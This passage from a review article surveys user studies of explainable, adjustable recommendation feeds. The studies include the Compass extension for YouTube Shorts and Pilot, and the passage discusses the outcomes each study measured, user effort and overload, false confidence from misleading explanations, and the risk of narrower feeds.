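The ratings were also at a disadvantage because this type of recommender can learn from films people like but discards the ones they dislike. The software could, however, use students' rejections of pairs. A recommender that learned from ordinary dislikes might have narrowed the gap.

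Each student spent ten hours making 330 judgements about films, or nearly two minutes on each, and was paid €10 an hour, although Ghazimatin and Saha Roy describe the feedback as lightweight. The study is good evidence that such feedback can improve later recommendations, but it doesn't show that people would give it while scrolling.

### Ten days with Compass

The Compass extension tries to solve that problem by asking for corrections while the user is watching. A user of YouTube Shorts creates a preference by giving it a title and choosing "See More" or "Avoid". Compass writes a short description of what the preference covers and revises it as she watches. If she has asked for scientific fun facts and a video about human culture comes up, Compass may ask whether that counts, and her answer changes the description. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may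 suggest a preference against video games.

Compass also explains some of its own actions. It shows a brief notice when it steers or alters the feed, and a periodic summary of how a preference has affected recent videos, for example "10 matching videos in the past 48 hours".

*Compass* reports a field study with 15 people, who used the extension for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a baseline in which they could write preferences on a separate page. The baseline filtered out unwanted videos, and it simulated likes once, when someone created a "See More" preference. After that, the person had to press a button to make it steer the feed again.

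| | Compass (8 people) | Baseline (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| refinements per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| rounds of simulated activity per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| videos inserted, in total | 107 | 0 |
| share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the baseline version made one refinement in total. One person forgot the system existed. Another couldn't tell whether their preferences were too vague, because nothing showed how the software had interpreted them. People with Compass made 92 refinements, 73 of them without leaving the feed. This supports the worry about preference debt, since almost nobody maintained their preferences unless something on the screen prompted them to.

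*Compass* attributes the better match between its feeds and people's preferences largely to simulated activity, which Compass ran nearly four times as often as the baseline did. Compass also inserted matching videos directly. The timing also suggests that people's refinements were not the main cause. Compass feeds matched people's preferences well from the start and stayed about the same even as refinements accumulated. The baseline feeds started much lower and improved by about six percentage points more per session, but they never caught up.

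Both versions automatically removed videos that matched "avoid" preferences, so comparing the two groups on these preferences gives a rough check of whether the extra refinements improved feeds. The groups' feeds did not differ significantly here. With 15 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but there is no sign that the extra refinements helped.

The study compared a package of features with a version that lacked most of them, so it can't separate the effects of the notices and summaries from those of the prompts, the simulated likes and the inserted videos. People with Compass felt more in control, rating this 5.28 on average against 4.19 for the baseline (p = 0.032). They may have felt that way because the feed improved, because Compass showed them what it was doing, or both. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and call the results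 suggestive.

### Which outcomes each study measured

| Study | Understanding | Trust | Willingness to edit | Success of the edits | Better feed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and colleagues | awareness of filtering | – | participants' own reports | – | satisfaction only |
| Rader and colleagues | beliefs and judgements | – | – | – | – |
| Knijnenburg and colleagues | ratings | – | – | – | ratings in the same session |
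| ter Hoeve and colleagues | ratings of sample reasons | ratings of sample reasons | – | – | articles opened only |
| Kulesza and colleagues | measured | – | – | efficiency of corrections | – |
| Ghazimatin and Saha Roy | – | – | – | through later ratings | ratings within three weeks |
| Goyal and colleagues | predictability ratings | ratings | choices in one session | repairs observed, not scored | – |
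| *Compass* | interviews | – | number of refinements | – | match with preferences over ten days |

FAIRY doesn't fit any of the columns, because nobody acted on its explanations.

The two 2026 studies in the table covered more ordinary use than most of the older experiments, but neither compared people who had explanations with people who had the same controls and no explanations. Two studies from earlier sections offer limited evidence. In Meta's live test of Shape Your Feed, showing people reasons they could react to made no measurable difference until the ranker acted on their reactions. In the film study by Schaffer and colleagues, people who could see recommendations change made more useful deletions than people who couldn't. Together, these results suggest that an explanation helps when it guides an edit and the edit has an effect, though neither study tested the kind of per-item explanation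 described here.

### Effort and overload

Many people don't want to work on their feeds. Five of the ten participants in Pilot's second study said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening it, and one said they would "just close my tab and open Reddit". In the Bonsai study, too, most people either settled on a feed early or found that their first feed fell short.

Explanations could add to people's effort by giving them more to read, but the number of controls didn't determine how much effort people felt they were making. Four of Pilot's participants found a simpler set of controls more demanding than a richer one, mainly because they had to correct its mistakes. One spent longer with the richer set but still called it less effort because each action was more directed. If uncertainty is what tires people, an explanation that quickly identifies the right rule should save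 them work.

Participants' willingness to put in effort also depended on the feed. Four would do more when more was at stake, and one would do a lot for research papers but little for travel or food. Builders can therefore expect explanations to get more use in a feed for work than in one for passing the time.

The evidence for overload is stronger. As Pilot added features, the number of people who agreed that the controls interfered with reading rose from one to three to five. No other drawback increased with every addition. Five people suggested a separate mode for curating. Compass, however, added prompts to the feed itself without making the extension seem harder to use. It scored 84.1 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 83.2 for the baseline. Its prompts consisted of one question about the video on the screen, while Pilot's full set of features attached scores,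 labels and buttons to every post.

These findings support the earlier advice to show most explanations only when people tap for them, and the feed can put totals for each rule on a separate page. This suits the people who rejected detail while reading but wanted it when fixing their feeds. It won't help those who never open the explanations or the page. A short prompt after several unwanted posts in a row may work better for them.

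### False confidence

An explanation can also give people unwarranted confidence in a feed. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes researchers who ran their own advertising campaigns to check Facebook's "why am I seeing this?" notices and found the explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Those notices date from around 2017 and concerned advertisements, but the TikTok audit described earlier found false reasons on ordinary videos too.

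Better records can prevent false reasons, but they can't stop people from reading too much into true ones. The experiment by Rader and colleagues is worrying because explanations convinced people that they knew more about the system but didn't help them as much to judge its results. In the FeedVis study, people later changed what they liked and whom they interacted with, but most had no way to check whether this had any effect. Placebo sliders show that people can feel in control even when the controls do nothing.

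Pilot offers some evidence in the other direction. Its participants became wary when the feed didn't match what they had asked for, and five deliberately tested it by reversing a preference or sending several signals and watching what happened. People who can see a rule's effects have a chance to lose confidence in it when they should. This is a good reason to judge explanations partly by whether trust falls when the explanation or the control is faulty, because a study that counts every rise in trust as a success can't detect misplaced trust.

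### Narrower feeds

If explanations make it easier to remove unwanted posts, people may end up with feeds that contain only what they already like. In *More Than Justifications*, a study of news readers, more than half were inclined to turn personalisation off, often because they worried about bias or filter bubbles. Most also thought it important to know where news items came from before trusting a recommender.

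Compass found no significant difference in diversity between its two groups' feeds, even though Compass feeds contained far more of what people had asked for. One participant, whose feed was full of classic rock, used a preference to bring in electronic music and doubted it would have appeared otherwise. But a study of 15 people over ten days could miss gradual narrowing. Much of the steering was also designed to add videos, which is less likely to narrow a feed than excluding more and more of them.

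In Pilot's second study, six of the ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of things they hadn't seen before, but none could ask for these directly. All of Pilot's controls act on particular kinds of post, so an explanation can lead someone to the rule that promotes climate posts but not to a setting for the variety of the whole feed. One participant wanted about 10% of the algorithm to ignore them. A builder could offer a setting that reserves two of the first 20 places for posts chosen without regard to the user's rules, and label those posts like any other experiment.
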